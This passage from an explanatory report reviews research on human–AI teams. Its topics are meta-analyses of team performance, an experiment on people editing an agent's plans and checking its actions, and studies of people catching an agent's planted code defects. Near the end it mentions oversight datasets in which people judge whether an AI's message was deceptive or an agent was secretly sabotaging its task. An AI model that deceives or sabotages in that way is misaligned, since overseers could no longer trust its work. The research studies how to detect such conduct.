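| 95% confidence interval | 0.53 to 0.74 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Team against the better member | −0.23, from 370 effect sizes | −0.35, from 171 effect sizes |
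| 95% confidence interval | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The 171 effect sizes come from only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the gain over the person alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained statistically significant, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. Another reason the estimated gain over people alone may be too high is that smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished. The 2024 data had the same pattern. One statistical method for filling in missing experiments added none, but Vaccaro and colleagues say this doesn't fully resolve the concern.

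*Heterogeneity*, the variation between results beyond what chance would produce, was high in both meta-analyses. In *AutoAnalysis* it accounted for 92.9% of the variation in the gain over people alone and 93.8% of the variation in the comparison with the better member. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features of the experiments, called moderators, that might explain it:

| Feature of the experiment | Gain over the person alone | Result against the better member |
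|---|---|---|
| AI stronger than the person when alone | Larger (p = 0.007) | No link reported |
| Person and AI handle different parts of the task | Larger (p = 0.005) | Better (p = 0.031) |
| AI explains its output | Larger (p = 0.002) | No link reported |
| Participants are crowdworkers | Smaller (p < 0.001) | No link reported |
| Form of the output | Varies (p < 0.001) | No link reported |
| Type of data | Varies (p = 0.003) | No link reported |

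A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect. It doesn't measure the size of the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas for future experiments. The value of 0.031 would miss the usual threshold after a standard correction for two tests. The features also overlap, which makes the effects of relative ability and task type hard to separate. The AI outperformed people by a wider margin in decision tasks than in creation tasks, where people and AI performed similarly.

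### Dividing the task

Dividing the labour is the only feature in *AutoAnalysis* with a reported link to better results against both baselines. The 2024 collection included only three experiments that divided the labour, with four effect sizes. Their average against the better member was 0.22, but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, includes zero. The three experiments divided the work in very different ways, according to Vaccaro and colleagues' descriptions.

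In an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2021), physical therapists gave feedback on which features an AI should consider for a particular patient, and the AI then made the assessment. Together they were right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI without this feedback and 75% for the therapists alone. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the AI supplies information and a person makes the final judgement.

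Hemmer and colleagues (2023) had an AI decide whether it or a person should classify each image. The AI kept the images where its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and gave the rest to the person. Together they reached 84% accuracy, against 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues (2022), an AI wrote a summary and a person edited it. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's summaries and 5.8 for those people wrote alone. Dividing the work did not help when the person had to start from a draft by the AI, which was the weaker writer.

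### Whether people had a chance to learn

People can learn when to overrule an AI only if they find out which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants this *outcome feedback*. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

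Compared with the better member, the average g was 0.12 in experiments with feedback and −0.17 in those without it. The difference, estimated directly rather than by subtracting the averages, was 0.34, with a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

Feedback made a larger difference where the AI explained its answers. The average was 0.30 with explanations and feedback, compared with −0.31 with explanations alone. An explanation can make an answer sound convincing whether or not it is right, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to trust. This dependence on feedback could be why the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect of explanations. *AutoAnalysis* linked explanations to larger gains, but it measured gains over people alone, a much easier baseline, so the two findings don't conflict.

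The combined result comes from 24 effect sizes, and only four of the ten papers with feedback tested explanations. None of the ten compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so the papers that gave feedback may differ from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked this by adding other features to the model one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Feedback also teaches less when it is late or unreliable, such as when a traveller discovers at the airport that the agent booked the wrong day.

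### Is the better of the two a fair baseline?

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most people expect a combination of a person and AI to outperform both, because otherwise one would use the better of the two. A reviewer of their 2024 paper, in the correspondence Nature Human Behaviour published as *Peer Review Information*, adds that outperforming the person alone is not enough, because a strong tool that helps a weak user does that, as do Google, Word and Photoshop. At the reviewer's suggestion, the researchers changed their term for a gain over the person alone from "weak synergy" to "augmentation".

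But using the better member requires knowing whether that is the person or the AI. The meta-analyses use scores to identify the better member, while an office often has to choose before it has any scores. In the fake-review task, an office that chose between the person and the AI by coin toss would expect 64% accuracy. The team scored 69%, so it is the worse choice only if the office already knows the AI is better.

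Choosing the higher score afterwards also raises the baseline slightly. Suppose an AI and the average person are equally good, and the experiment measures the person's average from 25 participants. If those participants happen to score above the AI, their inflated score becomes the baseline, but if they score below it, the AI's score is used instead. On average, this makes the baseline about 0.08 standard deviations too high. The bias shrinks as the gap between the person and the AI grows, so it can't account for the whole loss of 0.23.

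For an office that already uses an AI, the relevant comparison is between the team and the AI alone. Across all 370 effect sizes in the 2024 data, the average difference was 0.30 in the team's favour, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. Adding a person made the AI's results worse on average only where the AI was already better than the person, so it would be wrong to cite −0.23 as evidence that this usually happens.

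### The argument for removing the person

Where the AI is stronger, it may seem to follow that an office should remove the person. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers behind both meta-analyses, rejects a similar inference. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports his view that giving up on collaboration is the wrong lesson, and that organisations need to learn which combinations work. The argument for removal depends on four premises:

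- The score captures everything that matters about the result.
- The person has no relevant information that the AI lacks.
- All errors cost the same.
- The experiment resembles the setting where people will use the AI.

Even if all four hold, some teams may gain despite the average loss. Among comparisons with a stronger AI in the 2024 data, the average effect is −0.53 and the variance between true effects is 1.25. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly a third of them are above zero. An office would need to test its own team to know whether it gains or loses.

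Many of the pooled experiments measure only overall accuracy, which can leave out part of the goal. Another reviewer in the correspondence published by Nature Human Behaviour notes that a solution can score well and still conflict with human values. For example, the reviewer says, pandemic shutdowns improved the climate, but few would want to confine people for that purpose. A person may notice that the target is wrong. However, accuracy also omits the time and wages that supervision requires, and counting those would strengthen the case for removing the person.

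The objection that people have information the AI lacks is stronger for some tasks than for others. In the fake-review experiment, people read the same text as the AI and had no private facts to add. A traveller does have private facts, but could give them to the AI at the start and then leave it to work. The therapists in Lee and colleagues' study contributed in much this way.

Differences in severity between errors matter most when errors are rare. A third reviewer argues that people supervise algorithms in bail decisions and radiology because of rare but serious failures, and that even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point in the final paper and suggest scores that weight errors by their severity. The objection depends on people catching the serious errors without introducing many others. If an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a person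 who corrects 40% of its errors would help on balance only if they introduced errors into fewer than 4 in 10,000 of its correct outputs. If each corrected error were 100 times as harmful as each introduced one, the person could introduce errors into up to about 4% of them. Average accuracy can't show whether people meet either limit.

Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to a particular workplace. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online settings in which participants had one task at a time. Supervisors might do better than people in a single session if they see the outcomes of their decisions for months, or worse if they answer email while they review the AI's work. The 2024 meta-analysis also left out tasks that the person or the AI could not do alone, which include some of the work where a partner is most necessary.

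The experiments resemble real use even less when the AI is an agent. In 283 of the 370 effect sizes, the AI offered one solution, and in 85 it offered several. In the other two, it carried out its solution unless a person vetoed it. The 2024 averages therefore describe people who receive an answer and decide what to do with it. They contain almost no evidence about people who edit an agent's plan or stop it between actions. That evidence has to come from experiments with agents that act.

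## Editing plans and correcting actions: a controlled experiment

In the experiment that includes the London–Amsterdam flight task, He and colleagues tested whether people improve an agent's plans and its actions. They gave 248 people the same agent and the same six tasks, but let only some edit the agent's plans and only some check its actions. On average, involvement made little difference to the results, but its effect varied greatly by task. People turned some failures into successes on tasks that the agent almost always failed, but they also caused some failures on tasks it almost always got right.

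### Four groups, one agent

The experiment had a 2×2 design, which means that it varied two things independently and so had four groups:

| | Actions run automatically | Person checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan stands | 63 people | 64 people |
| Person can edit the plan | 61 people | 60 people |

People who could edit the plan could add, delete, rewrite and split steps, and open a list of the agent's available actions. People who checked actions could approve each one, send feedback or replace it with an action of their own. After seeing the result, they could also ask the agent to try the step again. Nobody could return to the plan once execution had begun.

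Most participants used these tools. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one. Together they deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Of the 124 who checked actions, 114 intervened at least once. They specified an action themselves 445 times, and sent feedback 91 times before an action ran and 163 times afterwards. People evidently found it easier, or safer, to specify the right action than to explain to the agent what was wrong.

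He and colleagues recruited 347 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants earned about £8 an hour, plus 5p for every high-quality plan and every correct result. The researchers excluded those who failed an attention check and four others who had produced more than three low-quality plans in six tasks. Only people who edited plans could exceed that limit, because just one of the agent's own plans counted as low quality. Excluding those four therefore removed some of the worst editors and makes editing look slightly better than it was.

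### Six tasks and how the researchers scored them

The tasks came from UltraTool, a collection of planning problems for agents. In a small pilot study, people rated how risky it would be to rely on an agent for each of ten tasks, and the researchers kept three from the riskier half and three from the safer half. The agent's plans were flawed for all three riskier tasks and correct for all three safer ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a flawed plan.

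| Task | Flaw in the agent's plan | Plan quality |
|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step | 2 |
| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 3 |
| TV repair | A last step that matches no available action | 3 |
| Alarm | None | 5 |
| Flights | None | 5 |
| Trip to Japan | None | 5 |

The researchers scored every edited plan by hand on the same five-point scale. A plan that leaves out part of the request gets 1. A plan that covers the request but breaks the required format, such as by putting two actions into one step, gets 2. A plan gets 3 if at least one step would lead to the wrong action, and 4 if some detail is missing or wrong. Only a complete and correct plan gets 5.

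To score the results, He and colleagues used two measures. The strict one requires the agent's sequence of actions to match a reference sequence exactly. *Execution accuracy* requires only a correct result, so an extra flight search doesn't lower the score. The difference matters most when people take part, because they tend to add harmless actions. In the TV repair task, people who checked actions without editing the plan matched the reference in 12% of cases but got a correct result in 42%. The figures below are for execution accuracy.

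| Task | No involvement | Checked actions only | Edited plan only | Edited and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Credit card payment | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| TV repair | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Alarm | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Flights | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Trip to Japan | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

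### A flawed plan that few people repaired

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan had two main steps, one for logging in and one for both transactions. The agent turned each main step into a single action, so it logged in, bought the euros and stopped. No one in the two groups with automatic plans got the right result. Participants couldn't fix the problem by checking the actions, because the sale never appeared as an action and they had no way to add one in the interface.

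People could fix the plan by splitting its second step during editing. Among those able to edit, average plan quality rose from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4, and execution accuracy rose from zero to 0.10 without checks and 0.13 with them. Both improvements are statistically significant. Since the agent alone was never right, people could not turn a correct result into a wrong one, so the accuracy figures are also the repair rates. Around nine in ten people who could edit the plan, and had a tutorial explaining the one-action rule, still ended with a failed task.

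### A correct plan that people made worse

The alarm task asks for an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning except Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. The agent's plan was perfect, and the agent alone succeeded 95% of the time. Editing lowered the plan's average quality from 5.0 to 4.3 in the group that didn't check actions and to 4.8 in the group that did. Accuracy fell significantly, from 0.89–0.95 with the agent's own plan to 0.75–0.82 with an edited one.

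Accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.75 when people edited without checking. If the groups were otherwise alike, these people must have spoiled at least 21% of the runs that would have succeeded, which is a high rate for such a simple task. Deleting was by far the most common edit, and deleting a step also removed the details under it, which the agent needed to fill in its actions. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed, and someone with that view might well have deleted the time or the day. Some edits may have been sensible but still scored as wrong, such as moving the evening alarm to the morning because it looked like a mistake.

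Editing also significantly lowered plan quality in the other two tasks with perfect plans, to between 4.6 and 4.8, and in the TV repair task, where the agent's plan was already flawed. Users were supposed to delete that plan's final step, sending a notification, which had led the agent to request the same repair twice. Instead, average plan quality fell from 3.0 to 2.7 or 2.9. Of the six tasks' plans, editing improved only the currency plan.

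### A correct plan that the agent carried out badly

For the trip to Japan, the plan had the agent draw up several itineraries, ask the user to choose one and then book hotels. During execution, the agent usually picked the first itinerary without asking, although only the second met the request, and then booked hotels for the wrong route. Without human involvement, it succeeded 6% of the time. Editing the plan made no real difference because the plan was already correct.

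People who checked the actions could replace the first route with the second. Accuracy rose from 0.06 to 0.23 among those with the agent's plan, and from 0.03 to 0.22 among those who had also edited the plan. This was the clearest benefit of involvement in the experiment, but more than three quarters of the people who could choose the right route still ended with the wrong result. To find the error, they had to compare the itineraries with a request that named travel dates, seven sights, a fixed day for one of them and a hotel budget.

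Execution accuracy did not differ significantly in the remaining three tasks. In the credit card task, the researchers say that the agent couldn't complete everything correctly without the full card number. Yet the unattended agent succeeded 78% of the time, so the gap in the plan seems to have mattered less than they expected. In the flight task, the agent succeeded 98% of the time alone and 90% to 92% of the time with each form of human involvement.

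### Why the average hardly moved

People who edited plans and checked actions had the highest average accuracy, 0.56. The agent alone reached 0.54, or two fewer correct results per hundred tasks. People who only checked actions reached 0.53, and people who only edited plans reached 0.47. He and colleagues found no significant difference between participants who could edit plans and those who couldn't. The group that did both needed more time, and the researchers paid its members for 10 minutes beyond the planned 30.

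These averages depend on the mix of tasks. In the currency and Japan tasks, the agent was wrong at least 94% of the time, so even a low repair rate could raise accuracy. In the alarm and flight tasks, it was right at least 95% of the time, so even a modest damage rate could lower accuracy. The break-even condition predicts both effects. More tasks like the alarm would have made involvement look harmful, and more like the Japan trip would have made it look useful.

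The absence of a significant difference is also fairly weak evidence that there was no effect. With 124 people in each group and a single task that succeeds about half the time, the observed gap must be at least about 12 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers were testing four hypotheses, so they used a stricter threshold of 1.25%, which requires a larger gap. Losses like the ones in the flight task could therefore be real or due to chance.

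### Why people trusted flawed plans

He and colleagues expected that people who edited a plan would examine it more critically and learn when to trust it. They asked participants whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome. Trust counted as calibrated if the person said yes to a plan that scored 5 or no to any other plan. The average calibration score was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four groups, so editing did not help. In the alarm task, editing lowered the calibration score from 0.94 and 0.97 to 0.80 and 0.90, probably because people kept trusting plans they had just made worse.

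Someone who trusted every plan would score 0.50, because half the plans were correct. People came close to doing that. In the two groups that couldn't edit, everyone saw the same plans, so the share who trusted each plan can be calculated from the scores. It ranged from 79% to 97% for flawed plans and from 81% to 97% for correct ones. On average, people in these groups trusted flawed and correct plans equally often, 87% of the time.

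One reason is that the flaws in the plans did not look like mistakes. The currency plan was a numbered list that named both transactions with the right amounts and currencies, so a reader who compared it with the request line by line would find everything there. To see the problem, the reader had to imagine how the agent would turn the list into actions. The credit card plan, by contrast, left something out, but a person could notice this only by knowing that the payment would need a longer card number. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of the plan, so that people can see what their edits will do.

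The plans also looked good enough to discourage effort. One participant found planning difficult and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The same person suggested that users instead try out the plan, observe what happens and then return to it. The researchers similarly propose that the agent first run the whole task in a simulation, so that the person can decide from the result whether to step in.

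Among people who had used automatic assistants more, and those more inclined to trust technology in general, trust in the results of execution was slightly less well calibrated, with correlations of −0.20 and −0.17. Neither factor was related to how well people did the tasks.

The measure of trust in plans has a weakness. People were asked about the outcome, but their answers were scored only on whether the plan was perfect. Trusting the credit card plan therefore counted as wrong, although it led the unattended agent to a correct result 78% of the time, while trusting the Japan plan counted as right, although the agent then failed 94% of the time. The measure of trust in execution avoids this problem by comparing people's answers with the actual results. It too was almost the same in every group, between 0.64 and 0.66, and checking the actions made no significant difference.

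### More effort and less confidence

After the last task, participants filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire on mental effort. Involvement in planning and involvement in execution affected different parts of it:

| Part of the questionnaire | Involvement in planning | Involvement in execution |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Significant | Not significant |
| Physical demand | Not significant | Not significant |
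| Time pressure | Significant | Not significant |
| Own performance | Not significant | Significant |
| Effort | Not significant | Significant |
| Frustration | Significant | Not significant |

Follow-up comparisons confirmed that people who took part in both stages reported a higher load. Editing plans seems to have been more unpleasant than correcting actions, since the person has to foresee what the agent will do. People reported their load only once, for the whole session, so we can't tell whether it was higher for flawed plans than for correct ones.

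*SHRIMP* (2026), a study of household robots, reports a similar drawback. Participants who could edit the robot's plan felt more in control than those who could only see it, but they also reported a higher load. When each task was analyzed separately, the increase was significant only for cleaning the table, the easiest of the three. Considering a plan in detail may feel most burdensome when the task hardly needs one.

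In He and colleagues' experiment, people who could edit plans were also less confident in the planning than those who left everything to the agent, and people who checked actions were less confident in the execution. The group with no involvement was the most confident at both stages, even though it got the wrong result in 46% of its tasks.

There is little sign that lower confidence made people doubt the right things, which would have been an improvement. Trust was no better calibrated in the groups with lower confidence. Across all groups, confidence in a plan had a correlation of only 0.14 with the plan's quality but −0.53 with how risky the person thought the task was, so people seem to have based their confidence more on the stakes than on the plan.

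### Is checking actions safer than editing plans?

He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution brings "more consistent benefits" than involvement in planning. A plan edit comes before anything has happened and can affect every later action. When people check an action, they see one concrete proposal with its details filled in, and they can accept it unchanged by pressing a button. Mistakes in checking actions may therefore do less harm than mistakes in editing plans, which might explain the finding.

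The results support a modest version of the claim. Each task allows two comparisons between people who checked actions and people who didn't, one with the agent's plan and one with an edited plan. Accuracy was higher with checking in six of these twelve comparisons and lower in five, by at most 7 percentage points. In the twelve similar comparisons for editing, accuracy was higher with editing in four and lower in eight, by as much as 20 points. Checking was less harmful than editing, but its benefits were inconsistent, and it significantly improved the result in only one task, the Japan trip.

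The effect of checking also depended on whether people had been able to edit the plan. When the agent used its own plan, checking lowered accuracy in four of the six tasks, by 2 to 7 points, and raised it only for the Japan trip. When people had been able to edit the plan, checking raised accuracy in five of the six.

For its formal test of checking, the paper left out every case in which a person's edits had lowered the quality of the plan. The purpose was to keep bad plans from obscuring what happened during execution. But the choice favours involvement, because it removes failures from the two groups that edited and none from the others:

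| Average accuracy | No involvement | Checked actions only | Edited plan only | Edited and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Without the plans that editing made worse | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Full involvement's lead over the agent alone doubles from 2 points to 4. An organisation that lets people edit plans can't discard the plans they spoil, so the row with all cases is the relevant one for deciding how to use an agent.

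The exclusions matter less for the effect of checking. Among people who could edit, checking was associated with a gain of 9 points across all cases and 8 points after the exclusions. In the alarm task, however, people who edited did better if they also checked when all cases are included (0.82 against 0.75), but worse when the damaged plans are excluded (0.88 against 0.94). The apparent benefit of checking in that task therefore came from the damaged plans. People in the checking group either spoiled fewer plans or caught some of the consequences in time. They may have learned how the agent turned steps into actions by watching earlier tasks.

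The 9-point gap between the two groups of editors is worth testing separately. Given the spread of scores in the experiment, it is roughly 2.7 times its standard error, which would ordinarily count as significant. The paper's tests compared everyone who checked with everyone who didn't, so they weren't designed to detect this gap. But someone who picks the largest of several gaps after seeing the results will often find an impressive one by chance. He, Demartini and Gadiraju's *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"* (2025) contains the code and the records of what participants did, so other researchers could run this test and repeat the main analysis without dropping any cases.

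*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for developers, draws stronger conclusions than the experiment allows. It cites the experiment in recommending automatic planning with user-involved execution for many critical systems. Participants who worked this way had an average accuracy of 0.53, compared with 0.54 for the agent alone. But the experiment gave every error the same weight, so checking may still be worthwhile in a critical system. The guide also recommends that an expert approve the plan in the highest-risk cases. The participants weren't experts in the tasks or in the agent, so the experiment doesn't show how well an expert would do.

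The experiment also left out one of the main ways people can help, which is by contributing their own preferences. Participants worked from instructions somebody else had written, and the researchers had decided in advance which result was correct, so nobody could choose a preferred airport or change their mind. Participants could help only by finding the agent's mistakes, which may be the part of supervision people are least suited to.

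### What an older model can still show

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model far weaker than those behind the agents of 2026, so its success rates don't show what current agents can do. Even when the plan was perfect, the result was wrong in 235 of 717 cases. In 48.5% of these failures, the agent couldn't produce a usable action for some step. In another 48.9%, it chose the right actions but got a detail wrong, and in the remaining 2.6% it chose the wrong action. A stronger model would probably make far fewer of these mistakes and would be more likely to write a usable plan for the currency task.

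The findings about people are still relevant. A better agent leaves people fewer errors to fix and more correct work that they could damage. The alarm and flight tasks may therefore be a better guide to supervising a strong agent than the tasks that GPT-3.5-turbo nearly always failed. In both the alarm and flight tasks, accuracy was lower with every form of human involvement than when the agent worked alone. Applying these results to a stronger agent assumes that people would treat it the same way.

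Flawed plans from better models are also likely to look at least as convincing, since GPT-3.5-turbo already wrote well enough for 87% of people to trust its flawed plans. Better models don't automatically solve the problem of turning a plan into actions either. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), which tested agents on tasks such as using websites and repairing software, still reports that the handoff from planner to executor is an important source of failure. The experiment's rule that each step becomes one action may not carry over to newer systems, and some of the damage to plans could have come from people struggling with that format.

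Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer agent, although several studies are relevant to parts of it. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), 13 people from an industrial research laboratory repaired plans that could contain errors. Each person used two versions of an editor. The basic version offered only simple edits and general feedback, while the advanced version could also merge or split steps automatically and revise a selected part of the plan. People produced slightly better plans with the basic version, contrary to what the researchers expected, but automatic merging and splitting reduced mental effort.

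Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect and clean up the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits, much as the participant in the older experiment had proposed. Both groups checked less carefully as the session went on. At first they examined intermediate results, but by the end they accepted answers that looked plausible, and their trust in the automatic tools grew. The study had no condition in which the agent worked alone, so it can't show whether the editing was worth doing.

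In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues observed 20 professionals at a large technology company working with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave their jobs. The instructions stated that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that record. Left to itself, the agent built the substitute from the same information it then used to make the predictions. The model therefore seemed to be more than 90% accurate, but the figure was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 handed in work with this flaw.

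A much stronger agent had again produced work that looked finished but was wrong. Trust in AI was again a poor guide to quality. People who reported more trust before the session were much more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid.

Ma and colleagues also measured whether people understood what they and the agent had made, which the older experiment had not done. Those who stayed more involved tended to understand the work better but finish less of it. The seven participants with the best understanding completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whose understanding the researchers could assess. The seven's work was also somewhat more valid (62% against 51%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

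These results can't show that involvement caused either the better understanding or the unfinished work, because participants chose how much to leave to the agent. The time limit probably made the trade-off sharper. Participants had 30 minutes for an assignment that the company had given job applicants several days to complete, so examining the agent's work left them less time to finish the assignment.

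## Which of an agent's mistakes people notice

In the plan-editing experiment, people trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones, even though they could correct the agent. To correct an error, a person has to look at the work, find evidence of a fault, recognise what the evidence means, and fix the fault. The repair rate is the product of the success rates at these four steps, so it can be low even when no single step is very hard. If people succeed 80% of the time at each step, they repair 41% of the errors.

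*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded how far people got through these steps when they reviewed an agent's code. All 36 participants knew at least the basics of the Python programming language. Each did six short tasks, in two rounds of three, with an agent that wrote code directly into the participant's file.

In each round, the agent produced code for three tasks. One piece of code was correct, one was visibly broken, and one had a *silent defect*. The researchers had planted the faults. Visibly broken code failed an automatic check that participants had to pass before moving on, and a comment described the problem. Code with a silent defect passed the check but did not meet one of the task's requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent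 questions.

### A faulty refund

One task was to write a function that adds up what each club member owes. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges have no effect. The faulty code ignored refunds as if they were cancelled charges. For a hypothetical member who paid $40 and got $40 back, it would return $40 instead of zero.

The code passed the automatic check, so anyone who relied on that check would never look further. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, would not necessarily expose the defect. A sensible test could also miss it. For example, a participant might test a cancelled charge and get the right answer, because the code handled cancellations correctly.

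Participants could find the defect by reading the code or by running a test with a charge and an equal refund. Anyone who ran the test would have to recognise that $40 was the wrong answer, which is easier for someone who has already worked out the right one. After finding the defect, participants still had to correct the refund rule and confirm that the new version worked.

### Where people dropped out

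The researchers traced 71 cases in which a participant received code with a silent defect. In 65 of them, the participant did some checking beyond the required check, so people rarely failed because they didn't look at all. They ended up with working code in only 28 cases, a repair rate of 39%. The other 43 cases failed at these points:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
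| Checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant had no evidence of the defect. Participants were weakest at deciding what to test. Many left that to the agent by asking it to handle unusual inputs or to write the tests itself. A test written by the agent can be good, but the participant has to know what it covers. One participant who found a defect had noticed that the supplied example didn't test one of the requirements, and wrote a test for it.

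How often people succeeded also depended heavily on the defect:

| Task | What the faulty code did | Repaired | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waiting list | Kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Equipment status | Kept a machine's first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
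| Attendance | Dropped people from a class if they had attended another | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Class conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the conflicts task and 6.1 on billing, so rushing doesn't explain why they missed the conflicts defect. A likelier reason is that it appears only when one class ends at the exact minute another begins, while the billing defect affects any refund. Most people also know what a refund should do to a bill. With about 12 people per task, the order of the middle rows could be due to chance, but the gap between 1 and 9 is large.

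Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of whether the code worked. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. These ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who gave higher ratings in general were not more careful checkers.

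More skilled programmers also repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People who delegate to agents every day may be good at delegating but no better than others at finding the agents' mistakes.

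The study reports a repair rate but not how often participants broke correct code. By the break-even formula, a reviewer who repairs 39% of errors improves on an agent that is right 90% of the time only if they damage fewer than about 4% of its correct outputs. Dissanayake and colleagues also warn that short tasks with planted defects differ from real software projects. A real project has far more code to search, with no guarantee that it contains a defect.

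### What changed in the second round

Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They did better afterwards:

| Step reached | Round one (36 cases) | Round two (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required check | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
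| Fixed it after these steps | 25.0% | 48.6% |
| Fixed it by any route | 27.8% | 51.4% |

The last row includes two defects that people fixed without first running a relevant test. The share who looked further stayed the same, so the gain came from better checks and better reading of the results. When participants had evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in round one and 19 of 20 in round two. After accounting for differences between tasks, only the increases in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant. The increase in the share of cases with evidence, from 41.7% to 57.1%, could be due to chance.

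The improvement fits the earlier finding that people learn when to overrule an AI if they find out which answers were right. But every participant saw the results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing them from the effect of practice. The results may also have taught people something about the experiment. One participant concluded that the tasks probably contained traps, and so checked more carefully. An employee reviewing an agent's work has no such hint, and often no results to learn from. Average confidence on tasks with silent defects barely changed, from 4.17 in round one to 4.09 in round two.

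A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after visibly broken code, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is plausible, since people have little reason to suspect an agent that has just succeeded, but the 11 cases came from only six people, who may have been worse at finding defects. The researchers call the result suggestive.

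### When an AI helps with the checking

If people struggle to decide what to check, an AI could help them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers to see how such help affects them. The 3,957 questions came from eight datasets. Some asked whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether an agent was secretly sabotaging its task. Others tested reasoning or facts. The researchers looked for tasks on which an AI could make mistakes, and rejected several on which it was almost always right.

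Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of AI assistance and three with another. The most common answer in each group was the group's verdict. One assisted group saw up to three answers suggested by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with short reasons, in random order so that people wouldn't just take the first. For the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could change.

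Assistance barely changed overall accuracy. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. But the results look very different once the questions are separated by whether the AI, working alone, had got them right:

| | All questions | AI alone was wrong | AI alone was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help (compared with Sonnet) | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
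| No help (compared with Gemini) | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

(The paper reports the gains in the last column, 7.3 and 11.5 points, and the percentages there follow from its other figures.)

Among 1,000 typical questions, Sonnet alone gets 653 right and 347 wrong. People without help get 127 of those 347 right, and each of these answers could correct a mistake by the AI. With candidate answers, they get only 71 right, a loss of 56 possible corrections. They also get 48 more right among the 653 that Sonnet answered correctly, so their total falls by just 8, from 625 to 617. With Gemini, the total rises by 20, but people still correct about 53 fewer of the AI's errors.

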